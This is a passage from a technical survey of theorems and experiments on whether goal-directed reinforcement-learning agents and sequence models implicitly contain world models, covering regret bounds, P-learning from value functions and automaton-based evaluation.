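Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. A random policy explored the environment for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and they trained ten agents for each length of exploration. They then queried the agents with goals of depth up to 600. As in Cifuentes's method, the agents had to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

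At every length of exploration and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they satisfied no useful worst-case bound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The table gives the mean error over all transitions for some of the combinations tested.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of exploration | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
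| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more data could handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth n at which an agent kept its mean regret to 0.04 or less. The mean error of the recovered model fell roughly as n^(−1/2), as the theorem's bound does.

The paper's appendix describes the agents as model-based. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from the exploration data and planned with them. To choose between runs of successes and failures, it computed the probability of each from its model and picked the more likely one. The recovery procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an observer can infer a model from behaviour. But it cannot show that learning to pursue goals creates a model, because the designers had supplied one. The agents in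 *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, which learned from four goals without planning, are better evidence on that question.

The way the agents chose actions also explains why the procedure succeeded when the theorem's hypothesis failed. Richens and colleagues mention a variant of the theorem that assumes the agent has low regret according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. The procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. These agents chose optimally by their own estimates, so they meet the variant's assumption exactly.

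The remaining error would then come mainly from the agents' limited data, and the numbers support this. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the figures in the last column. Beyond depth 50, deeper questions hardly improve the recovered model. Using 20 times as much data reduces the error about fivefold, which is roughly what we would expect if error falls with the square root of the amount of data.

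This also makes the complete failures less surprising. Suppose P is 0.48 and an agent estimates it as 0.52. If it has to choose between 100 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, it chooses the successes. Their probability is only about 0.0003 times that of the failures, so the agent's regret is above 0.999, although its estimate is off by just 0.04. An agent with a good model can therefore have near-total regret on some goals of this kind, so the worst-case condition is much stricter than this sort of recovery requires.

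### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents. The theorem allows for model-free training, which learns values or actions directly, but implies that if such training produced an agent with low regret on all deep goals, the agent's policy would contain a world model, even if the agent did not plan with it. Leaving an explicit model out of the design would therefore not avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works. In environments too unpredictable to model, no training method could produce such an agent.

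The conclusion depends on what "general" means. An agent might write software, book travel and run a laboratory well enough for anyone to call it general, and still choose badly between "at most 12 successes in 50 tries" and "more than 12". The theorem would not apply to that agent, but it would apply to one that handled all the diagnostic goals and could not do most human jobs. The proof uses an agent's success on ordinary tasks only where those tasks resemble the diagnostic goals.

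### Training tasks and real requests

Some trained agents already take goals in linear temporal logic and can follow new combinations of them. Richens and colleagues say that these agents fit their setting precisely. The goals do have the right form, but the training tasks are much shallower than the theorem needs. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes a curriculum of increasingly difficult training stages. In one test environment, the final stage combines sequences of at most two steps with at most two alternatives, along with some tasks that continue indefinitely. In another, both limits are three.

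At depth 3, the theorem's procedure allows only one try. For P = 0.5, the bound on the error is then 0.5 even if the agent has no regret, and an observer could do as well by always guessing 0.5. The agents may generalize to deeper goals, but their performance in training does not guarantee it.

The standard for moving to the next stage is also an average. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), an agent leaves the first stage once it succeeds in 90% of its latest 256 episodes, so it can advance even if it always fails a tenth of the tasks. *PlatoLTL* (2026) uses a similar curriculum of up to seven stages, which starts with reaching one target and later adds things to avoid and further steps. These tasks reward reaching the right places in the right order. A diagnostic goal instead requires the agent to judge how often one action will work, and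 in half of the goal's options the agent needs that action to fail.

The agent's design may prevent it from facing such choices. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a set of benchmarks, compares six methods for training agents on temporal-logic instructions. Two represent the task to the policy as a single sub-goal. Some other part of the system must then choose between alternatives, so the trained policy alone would not reveal the preference that the proof relies on.

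*SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of more than 229,000 prompts that software developers gave to coding agents. *RealSWE* (2026) uses the 718 opening requests from this collection that users wrote themselves and that asked an agent to create new code or to debug. Such requests can be very deep in one sense, because fixing a bug may take a long series of steps. But they specify a result, and the agent can reach it by a route that avoids most of the environment's transitions, so success shows only that the agent coped with the transitions it met.

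Ordinary work sometimes contains a choice like those in the proof. Suppose a coding agent can either try an unreliable download up to three times or use another method that works 60% of the time. If each download succeeds independently with probability P, the download is the better choice when 1 − (1 − P)³ is above 0.6, or when P is above about 0.26. An agent that reliably chooses correctly must know whether P is above that threshold. Alternatives with different success rates would test other thresholds, as tickets at different prices did for the forecaster in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem. Training on many such tasks could therefore force an agent to learn how often downloads fail, but leave it ignorant of transitions that never affect a choice.

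## World-model theorems that assume only average or partial success

The goal theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent with low regret on every goal up to a given depth. Lu and colleagues prove that a common kind of agent cannot meet any such bound when depth is unlimited. They assume essentially the same environment as the goal theorem, and a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. If this policy is suboptimal on even one achievable goal, then for every δ below 1, its regret exceeds δ on some deeper goal.

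### How small shortfalls compound

The proof makes the agent repeat itself. Suppose an agent achieves some goal with 99% of the best possible probability. A longer goal asks it to do this N times and to return to its starting state in between. Its success, as a share of the best achievable, is then at most 0.99^N, which falls below a half after 69 repetitions and below a tenth after 230. In general, if the agent falls short by a share β each time, it breaks the bound δ once

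N ≥ log(1 − δ)/log(1 − β).

This assumes the agent approaches each repetition as it would the goal alone. But the agent receives the long goal as a whole, so it could in principle do better than this assumption implies.

The condition that the policy has no memory is a strong one. Suppose the goal is to take action a in state s and later take action b in the same state. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and the goal does the same thing on every visit to s, so it never succeeds, while an agent that remembers its first visit always can. Two sub-goals are therefore enough to break every bound for memoryless agents, without compounding. The goal theorem allows agents with memory, and the proposition proves nothing about them, though the arithmetic still applies to any agent that loses a constant share at each repetition.

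The proposition also doesn't rule out a bound up to a fixed depth, which is all the goal theorem needs. But it suggests that greater depth stops helping at some point. Suppose an agent loses 1% of the achievable success with each sub-goal, so that 1 − δ is 0.99ⁿ at depth n. For a transition with probability 0.5, the goal theorem's error bound then reaches its minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100. It rises to 0.39 at depth 501 and exceeds 1 at depth 1,001.

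### Predictions as bets

Nayebi keeps the diagnostic goals of the goal theorem but limits only the mean regret over them, and allows agents that choose at random. Each goal is a bet. With its opening action, the agent commits itself to a transition happening at most k times in n tries, or more than k times. (Here n counts tries, so the goal's depth is 2n + 1.)

One of the two options wins with probability ½ + γ and the other with probability ½ − γ, where γ is the margin of the bet. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w and otherwise plays perfectly, its regret is

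w × c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With a margin of 0.25, for example, the options win 75% and 25% of the time, and c is 2/3. An agent that picks the worse option 30% of the time wins 60% of its bets, so its regret is 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2, which is 0.3 × 2/3. Since c grows with the margin, regret divided by c is an upper bound on how often the agent picks the worse option in any bet with at least that margin.

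To estimate the transition probability P, an observer adds up the agent's probability of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to n, subtracts a half, and divides by n. With n = 10 tries and P = 0.3, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, so the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25.

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. When k is close to the median number of successes, the bet is nearly even, and a wrong choice costs so little that regret cannot exclude it. The number of such values of k is at most about 2t√(nP(1 − P)), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). For all other values of k, the mean regret limits the weight on wrong bets. Dividing by n and averaging over all transitions gives

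mean error ≤ t/√n + δ/c + terms of order 1/n,

where δ is now the mean regret.

With a margin of 0.25, t is √3, or about 1.73. For n = 400 and a mean regret of 0.02, the bound is 1.73/20 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.087 + 0.03, or about 0.12. The neglected terms add less than 0.01. The margin is a cut-off in the proof rather than a property of the agent, so an observer may choose the value that gives the tightest bound. Here the best margin is about 0.17, which lowers the bound only to 0.11.

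In the worst-case theorem, greater depth makes the error shrink to zero even when regret is high. Here the error does not shrink to zero, because c is always below 1 and the term δ/c does not depend on n. This error remains because a low mean regret allows complete failure on some transitions. Suppose an agent bets perfectly on 98% of transitions but treats the other 2%, which are impossible, as certain. Its mean regret is 0.02 however many tries the bets involve. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it would be completely wrong about 40 of the 2,000 transitions.

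Even exact transition probabilities can't answer some causal questions. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the next state is 0 or 1. In one environment the action makes no difference, and in another, action 1 reverses the result. Either action leads to state 1 half the time in both environments. But if action 0 has just led to state 1, action 1 would have led there too in the first environment and to state 0 in the second. Nayebi uses this example to show that no level of performance on the diagnostic goals can determine what would have happened after a different action.

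### Tests that an ignorant agent can pass

A policy that always bets on "at most k" needs no knowledge of the environment. Its regret on a transition with probability P, averaged over k, is at most P. For any state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of states. This policy's mean regret is therefore at most 0.02 in any environment with 50 or more states, which is as good as in the worked example.

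The theorem still holds for this agent. The observer would estimate every transition probability as 0, and with 50 states the mean error of that model is 0.02, well within the bound of 0.12. When most transitions are impossible or rare, a small mean error over all of them is little evidence that the model is accurate.

Nayebi's later theorems exclude such cases by requiring the tests to be informative. For some margin γ, the answer must be "yes" with probability at least ½ + γ in a fixed share of the tests, and "no" with at least that probability in a fixed share. This rules out sets of tests in which every bet is close to a coin toss, and sets in which the same answer is almost always right. The constant policies that satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem pose the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to make the right action vary.

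### What hidden states add

These later theorems concern agents that see only part of their environment. A test now specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set. If a share q of the tests have a margin of at least γ, the mean weight the agent puts on wrong bets in those tests is at most δ/(qc). With δ = 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, this bound is 0.06 when half of the tests qualify. When only 3% qualify, the bound is 1, so the agent could be wrong on all of them.

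An agent can bet correctly without knowing the odds. If rain has a probability of 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, betting on rain is right in both. Nayebi proves that an observer may be unable to tell such environments apart even if the agent answers every possible bet of this kind perfectly. The observer can estimate the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating this for K evenly spaced chances. The mean squared error of the estimates is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the agent's mean regret. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.21 if the mean regret is 0.02, and at most 0.05 if there is no regret. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the tickets at different prices in the example of Wentworth's forecaster.

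The result on memory also resembles Wentworth's. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after another, and the latest observation is the same in both. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet the same way each time. Whether it always bets on rain, never does or tosses a coin, its regret averages 1/3 over the two histories, which is c/2. An agent with mean regret δ can therefore merge two histories whose best bets are confident and opposite in at most 2δ/c of cases, or 6% for a mean regret of 0.02. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result does not assume exact optimality, but it applies only to distinctions that reverse a confident bet.

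If the tests fall into several blocks, such as questions about weather and questions about traffic, the limit for each block is the same limit divided by that block's share of the tests. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, meaning that the memory retains the information each block requires, even if it is all tangled together rather than held in separate components. If the environment switches between regimes in which the same test has opposite answers, the memory must also keep track of the regime. Nayebi likens the function of such lasting variables, though not any experience, to that of emotions.

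Another result concerns two agents that face the same tests. Suppose the mean regret of both tends to zero, the tests separate every pair of histories that call for different confident bets, and both memories are minimal, meaning they store no other distinctions. The two memories then match one to one, so the state of either determines the state of the other. Nayebi claims this only on the support of the evaluation distribution. Pairs of histories outside it don't affect mean regret, so one agent could merge them and the other keep them apart without either doing worse on the tests. Even within the support, the match can fail if either memory isn't minimal.

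### A change of distribution

All these bounds apply to the distribution of the tests, which usually differs from the training distribution. Suppose an agent's regret averages 0.01 over its training goals. If diagnostic goals make up half of these, mean regret on them is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, by the same arithmetic that limits regret in a single situation. If they make up one in a thousand, the formula gives a bound of 10. Regret cannot exceed 1, so training performance then places no limit on regret on the diagnostic goals. The table shows the resulting bounds on model error, again for 400 tries and a margin of 0.25.

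| Share of diagnostic goals in training | Largest possible mean regret on them | Bound on mean model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no limit) | None |

An observer who knew nothing could guess 0.5 for every transition probability and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Once the share falls below about 1 in 28, the bound is worse than this guess. The calculation also assumes that training covers the diagnostic goals evenly. If training concentrates on some transitions, the bound for the others is even weaker.

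Generalization from common goals may keep regret on rare ones far below these limits, but the theorem assumes nothing about how an agent generalizes.

### Failures that have to be independent

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes the worst-case condition, by letting the agent exceed a regret bound on a small share of tasks. It does this for the actions that an environment affords, meaning those that reliably have the intended result. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block that is within reach and has nothing on top of it, but not one across the room. The theorem guarantees a partial world model that covers only such actions.

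Suppose the agent's success probability is within 0.1 of the best possible on at least 90% of tasks of depth up to 400. The theorem then implies that the chance of a recovered transition probability being off by more than about 0.048 is at most about 4%. This is much stronger than the average-case bound, which would allow an agent to know nothing about a tenth of the transitions.

The difference comes from an assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. An agent that acts on a mistaken model violates this badly. If its model gives a transition a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.3, then in a test with 400 tries it bets wrongly for every k from about 120 to 240. Its errors cluster where its model is wrong. Independence would be reasonable for an agent with an accurate model and occasional random lapses, but the theorem is supposed to settle whether the agent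 has an accurate model.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues respond to their impossibility result with guarantees for single transitions. In their tests, an agent chooses between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r when the transition probability P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1), and r + 1 when P is above it. With ten tries and P = 0.3, it prefers exactly three successes to either two or four. P must therefore lie between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, about 0.318.

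If the agent's regret is at most δ on all n of these choices, with δ below one half, then the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 100, δ = 0.01 and P = 0.5, this bound gives 0.0076. The original goal theorem gives 0.050 for the same number of tries. But unlike the original bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it never falls below 0.031.

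The tests are also harder. With 100 tries and P = 0.5, the probability of exactly 50 successes is 0.0796, and the probability of exactly 51 is 0.0780. Choosing 51 gives a regret of about 0.02, so an agent with δ = 0.01 must avoid it, even though that choice lowers its success rate by less than 0.002. An agent that believed P to be 0.52 would fail this test.

The certification algorithm decides which transitions pass by comparing the agent's choices with the true value of P, or with a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. Someone who knows P exactly could subtract it from the agent's estimate, so the error bound adds little in that case. Lu and colleagues present the method as an audit of what an agent knows, not as a way to learn about the environment.

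They tested it on ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from 4,000 random steps and used those estimates to plan. The table shows the share of transitions that passed.

| Regret allowed (δ) | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |

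Certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, as expected, because the algorithm keeps the transitions on which the agent's choices agree with the true probabilities. The low pass rates are also unsurprising, since 4,000 steps allow only about 40 tries of each action in each state, too few for the accuracy the stricter tests require.

In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the transitions had passed certification, and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route, but it kept running into walls on the way to the pen and paper. This shows that certification can identify regions where plans are reliable, at least for an agent that plans with an explicit model.

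### Outside the certified set

Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail, because a poor choice may come from a wrong model or from bad planning with a good one. They prove that an observer cannot determine which by assuming the agent is competent.

Suppose an agent falls short of the best achievable success V by more than a share β on some goals that take at most n steps. An observer looks for a model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be within δ of optimal, where δ is less than β. Any such model must be wrong for at least one state and action, and the total probability that it assigns to the wrong next states must be more than

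(β − δ)V/((2 − δ)n).

The argument is that a model that misplaces at most a probability Δ at each step changes the chance of success over n steps by at most nΔ, so a nearly correct model cannot change it enough to make a bad policy look good. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 0.8 and n = 10, the model must misplace a probability of at least 0.017 somewhere. The theorem also includes the claim that a model of this kind can always be constructed, but the proof assumes that one exists.

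The result concerns the observer's model, not the agent's. An agent might perform poorly because it plans badly, even though its model is accurate. An observer who assumed that it planned well would then wrongly attribute false beliefs to it.

### Has the worst-case demand disappeared or moved?

In one respect, Nayebi's theorems support the conclusion that an agent that succeeds on average must have a world model. An observer can recover something about what the agent predicts even if it fails completely on some goals, chooses at random and sees only part of its environment. Real agents do fail completely on some goals, so allowing for such failure makes the theorems apply to many more of them.

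But the average has to give enough weight to the diagnostic goals. With 400 tries, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 802,000 of them. It also has about 4 × 10³⁰ single-step goals, because any set of its 100 state–action pairs can be the target now, next or eventually. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. If regret were averaged evenly over all goals up to the required depth, an agent could fail every diagnostic goal with almost no effect on the mean.

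The worst-case theorem's assumption covers every goal, so it includes the diagnostic ones. The average-case version weakens only the demand for success on each goal. It still needs the diagnostic goals, so whoever chooses the distribution has to include them and give them enough weight. The main difficulty therefore remains for an agent trained on ordinary tasks, because nothing in that training makes diagnostic goals common.

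The new form of the demand is still easier to satisfy deliberately. A designer can make diagnostic goals half of the training set or test the finished agent on them. About 18,000 randomly chosen goals are enough to estimate mean regret to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many goals there are. No random sample of that size could rule out a single complete failure among 802,000 goals. The tester needs to know the best achievable success on each goal, which depends on P. P is available in a simulator, but in an environment that nobody has modelled, the tester would first have to learn P, which is what the test is meant to show the agent knows.

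## Value-based agents trained on a handful of goals

An agent's choices show only which option it prefers. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning also learn values, which estimate how much reward each action will bring and can reveal much more. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues ask how many goals an agent must learn values for before those values fit only one world model. Often it needs far fewer than the goal theorem of Richens and colleagues requires. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, exact values for 20 goals can be enough, while an observer who relies on choices between counts in 50 tries needs about 100,000 diagnostic goals.

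### From values to a model

Suppose an agent receives a reward each time it enters a state, and the goal determines how large the reward is. The value of an action, Q, is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The Bellman equation splits this total into the next step and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), where m(s′) = r(s′) + γV(s′).

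Here r(s′) is the reward for entering s′ and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, so m(s′) is the value of arriving in s′. The value of an action is therefore the average of m(s′) over its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Q-learning, a standard training method, uses observations of the environment to adjust the agent's values, Q, until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Letcher and colleagues reverse this in a method they call P-learning, which keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment, P, until the two sides agree for every goal. P-learning needs the agent's values, its policy and each goal's reward function, but no further data from the environment.

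Several models may fit the same values. Suppose an action can lead to states A, B and C, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent values the action at 0.5. Every model that gives A and C the same probability fits, including one where the action always leads to B and one where it leads to A or C with a 50% chance of each. If P-learning starts with a probability of one third for each state, the predicted value is already 0.5, so the model doesn't change. Letcher and colleagues prove that the basic version of P-learning always ends at the best-fitting model closest to the one it started with.

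A second goal that values B at 1 and the other two states at 0 resolves the ambiguity, because the action's value is then the probability of B. A value of 1 means that B is certain, and a value of 0 means that A and C are equally likely. A value of 0.4 means that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

Values for a different policy or discount factor may not help identify the model. Suppose the agent can't leave A, B or C once it arrives, and they give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 at every step. A new discount factor then multiplies all three values by the same amount, and a new policy doesn't change them. Letcher and colleagues use an environment of this kind to show that values for a single reward function can fail to determine the model, even if the observer has them for every policy and discount factor.

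*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for a chosen set of policies and value functions. The paper presents this as an advantage, because an agent with limited memory can use a simpler model that ignores whatever doesn't affect those values. It also proves that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions become more varied, until only the true model remains. MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games, learns a value-equivalent model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) finds that this model struggles to evaluate policies it has not met in training, as one would expect if training had not fully determined the model.

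### How many goals the theory requires

The table shows how many goals are enough for exact values to determine a unique model. "Generic" means that almost any choice of reward function works and only exact coincidences fail. A Gaussian goal gives a reward that falls off smoothly with distance from a target, and a threshold goal gives a reward only within a fixed distance of the target.

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
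|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | One generic goal |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action | N − 1 generic goals if the observer knows which states these are, 2N − 1 if not |
| Finite, fully stochastic | At least as many goals as states, with rewards that span the state space |
| Continuous with d dimensions, deterministic | 2d + 1 generic Gaussian goals if values are smooth and the policy ignores the goal, or threshold goals covering the state space |
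| Continuous, stochastic | Gaussian goals filling some region, or threshold goals covering the state space, if the policy ignores the goal |

In a deterministic environment, an action has only one next state, so the action's value equals that state's value. The observer only has to find the state whose value matches. In the example above, a single goal would have been enough for an observer who knew that the action always had the same result. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already used this idea to recover next states from one value function.

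Matching fails if two states have the same value. Such ties are common in mazes that reward only the exit, where all cells at the same distance from it have the same value under the best policy. Adding a random amount to each cell's reward breaks the ties, but the remaining gaps can be tiny. If the values of 68 states are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the closest two are on average about 0.0002 apart. With one goal and γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees the right match only if the errors in the values are below about a quarter of that gap.

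In a stochastic environment, each goal provides one equation for the unknown probabilities. Goals span the state space if they include as many reward functions as there are states, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. One goal for each state is enough, apart from rare exceptions. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example in which this fails when the discount factor γ is exactly 1/√2 but works for every other γ. With approximate values, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the error in the values, and is larger if some goals nearly duplicate others.

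In continuous stochastic environments, the important factor is which part of the state space the goals cover. Gaussian goals in a small region can be enough because every state affects the value of every such goal at least slightly. But ten widths from its centre, a Gaussian reward is only about 2 × 10⁻²² of its maximum, so this guarantee means little when an agent has learned values approximately. Threshold goals avoid the problem by covering the whole space. Letcher and colleagues note that benchmarks often draw goals uniformly from a bounded region, which gives the training distribution broad support. But if those goals specify only positions, they do not cover speeds.

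These theorems assume that the agent's value estimates are accurate, not that it acts well. Even the value estimates of an agent that moves at random determine a world model if they exactly predict how much reward its moves will bring for enough goals. Accuracy is the demanding assumption because the error bounds require good estimates for every state and action, including those that training rarely visits.

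A unique model may still be inaccurate. When there are as many goals as states, you can replace the values with almost any table of numbers, even meaningless ones, and still get a single best-fitting model. That model may contain negative probabilities.

Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, had encountered the accuracy problem in a deterministic grid of four rooms. They trained an agent with every cell as a goal, so it had enough goals, but its values were inaccurate for some combinations of cell and goal, which made some of the inferred next cells wrong. Restricting the calculation to nearby cells and goals corrected the errors.

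### Three versions of FourRooms

Letcher and colleagues tested their theory in a similar grid, FourRooms, with 68 open cells and four actions. They extracted a model from each trained agent and used it to plan for two new tasks. In both tasks, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding unsafe cells, and entering one ended the episode with no reward.

| Version | What an action does | Training goals | Result of planning with the extracted model |
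|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time and turns 90° left or right a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results agree with the theory, but both depend on favourable details of the setup. In the deterministic version, every cell had its own random penalty, which broke the ties. In the windy version, the extraction assumed that the agent could only stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. This left five possible next states, for which four generic goals are enough.

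The general theorem requires 68 goals in the teleporting version, so success with 20 is more surprising. Part of the explanation may be that no action there has more than 16 possible results, which lowers the requirement to 31 generic goals even if the observer doesn't know which results are possible. It also helps that probabilities cannot be negative. If the action in the earlier example had been worth 1 instead of 0.5, the observer could have inferred from a single goal that it always leads to A, since no other state is worth that much.

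Too few goals can make a model dangerous to plan with. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on an earlier stage of the project, describes a test in a four-room grid of 68 states with one forbidden cell. A model extracted from values for 40 goals was perfect and led to the best safe route. A model from 35 goals led to a suboptimal route, and a model from 30 goals led to a dangerous plan.

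### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state is two angles and two speeds, which also determine the fingertip's position. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each requiring the fingertip to come within 0.2 units of a point one unit from the base. The theorem for threshold goals requires infinitely many goals, covering speeds as well as positions.

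The extracted model was nevertheless very accurate. Its normalized squared error was 0.00012, compared with 0.57 for the agent's values, on a scale where always guessing the average would usually score 1. Policies trained entirely inside the model were close to optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the base, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. Training had never rewarded speed, but speed affects where the fingertip will be later, and therefore the value of position goals.

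The model can be good even when the values are poor, because extraction relies on how the values relate to one another. Suppose every estimate is too high by 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The left side of the Bellman equation is then too high by 0.1 and the right side by 0.099, a mismatch of only 0.001. Q-learning tries to reduce such mismatches directly on transitions the agent has experienced. Training may therefore make the values consistent enough for extraction well before it makes them as accurate as the theorems assume.

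In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. An agent trained on four goal positions yielded a model with an error of 0.0067, which was good enough to plan for goals such as reaching a given speed or climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. A second agent, trained on four goal speeds, yielded almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

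Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The result also suggests that most of the remaining error has a common source. The team used the same training algorithm and extraction network for both agents.

### What the extraction network contributes

Where four goals don't determine the model, something else has to select among the models that fit. In Reacher and MountainCar, the extraction network predicts the current state plus a learned change. That change starts close to zero, so the network initially predicts almost no movement. This is a good starting point for an arm or a car that moves a little at each step, but would be a poor one for an environment with teleporters. The network also tends to make smooth predictions. In Reacher, the team fitted it on joint speeds between −1 and 1, yet planning with it worked for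 a target speed of 2, so it must have extrapolated well.

The accuracy of the extracted model still depends on the agent's values. Letcher and colleagues trained ten Reacher agents at each of 42 value-network sizes, all on the same four goals, and used the same extraction method throughout. Agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy. Because accuracy varied with the agent, the extraction network cannot have supplied the whole model. But the comparison varied only network size, so it does not show that better performance causes a better model, or how accuracy changes with the number of goals.

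Training may also have been more varied than the four goals suggest. The agents used hindsight experience replay, which in its standard form replays a past episode as if a position the agent reached had been the goal. If they used the standard form, the value network learned about many more goal positions, even though P-learning used its values for only four.

### Larger environments and less access

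These environments are small. An environment with twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, so if it is stochastic, the general theorem would require about a million goals. Far fewer might be enough if each action had only a few possible results. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and it does not cover agents that see only part of their environment or learn no action values. Someone who can observe only an agent's actions can infer less about the environment, because even optimal choices for immediate goals do not determine the transition probabilities.

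Some agents learn a value for each state but not for each action. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied one such agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game rewards each of 22 achievements once per episode and also rewards gains in health. The team changed one or two features of a game state at a time and checked whether the agent's value estimate changed as the rules implied.

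A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of cases, the agent valued having both a diamond nearby and the pickaxe above having only one or neither, compared with 25% for a random ranking. The figure for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, was 87.7%. The agent had evidently learned which combinations lead to reward. The test does not recover where any action leads, so it shows much less than a world model.

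The same agent also relied on a shortcut. It had no memory of its achievements and seemed to use the items it was carrying to judge how many rewards remained. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late game states, the late inventory lowered the estimated value of both scenes in 89.1% of pairs. In ordinary play, a full inventory nearly always means the agent has already collected most of the rewards, so training gave it little reason to distinguish carrying many items from having few rewards left.

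## Sequence models trained on routes, orbits and board games

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game, and usually learns by i.i.d. training. Researchers have trained such models on taxi routes, planetary orbits and board games. Because researchers know the rules of these domains exactly, they can check how much of the rules a model has recovered.

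### Testing a model against a known state machine

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a street network or a board game as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which the current state and the next move determine the next state. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and its destination. A sequence model recovers the automaton if it can generate every valid sequence of moves and no others. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model does this if and only if, after every valid sequence, it can generate all the legal next moves and no illegal ones.

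This is a worst-case condition, so a high average is weak evidence that it is met. Their example is a variant of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

They therefore use two tests that cover longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different states and checks whether the model distinguishes the continuations that are valid from only one of them. The tests correspond to the two halves of Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem, which requires the smallest sufficient memory for the half that matches compression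 and varied decisions for the half that matches distinction.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The taxi study used the pickup and drop-off points of real rides on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 89 million weights for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

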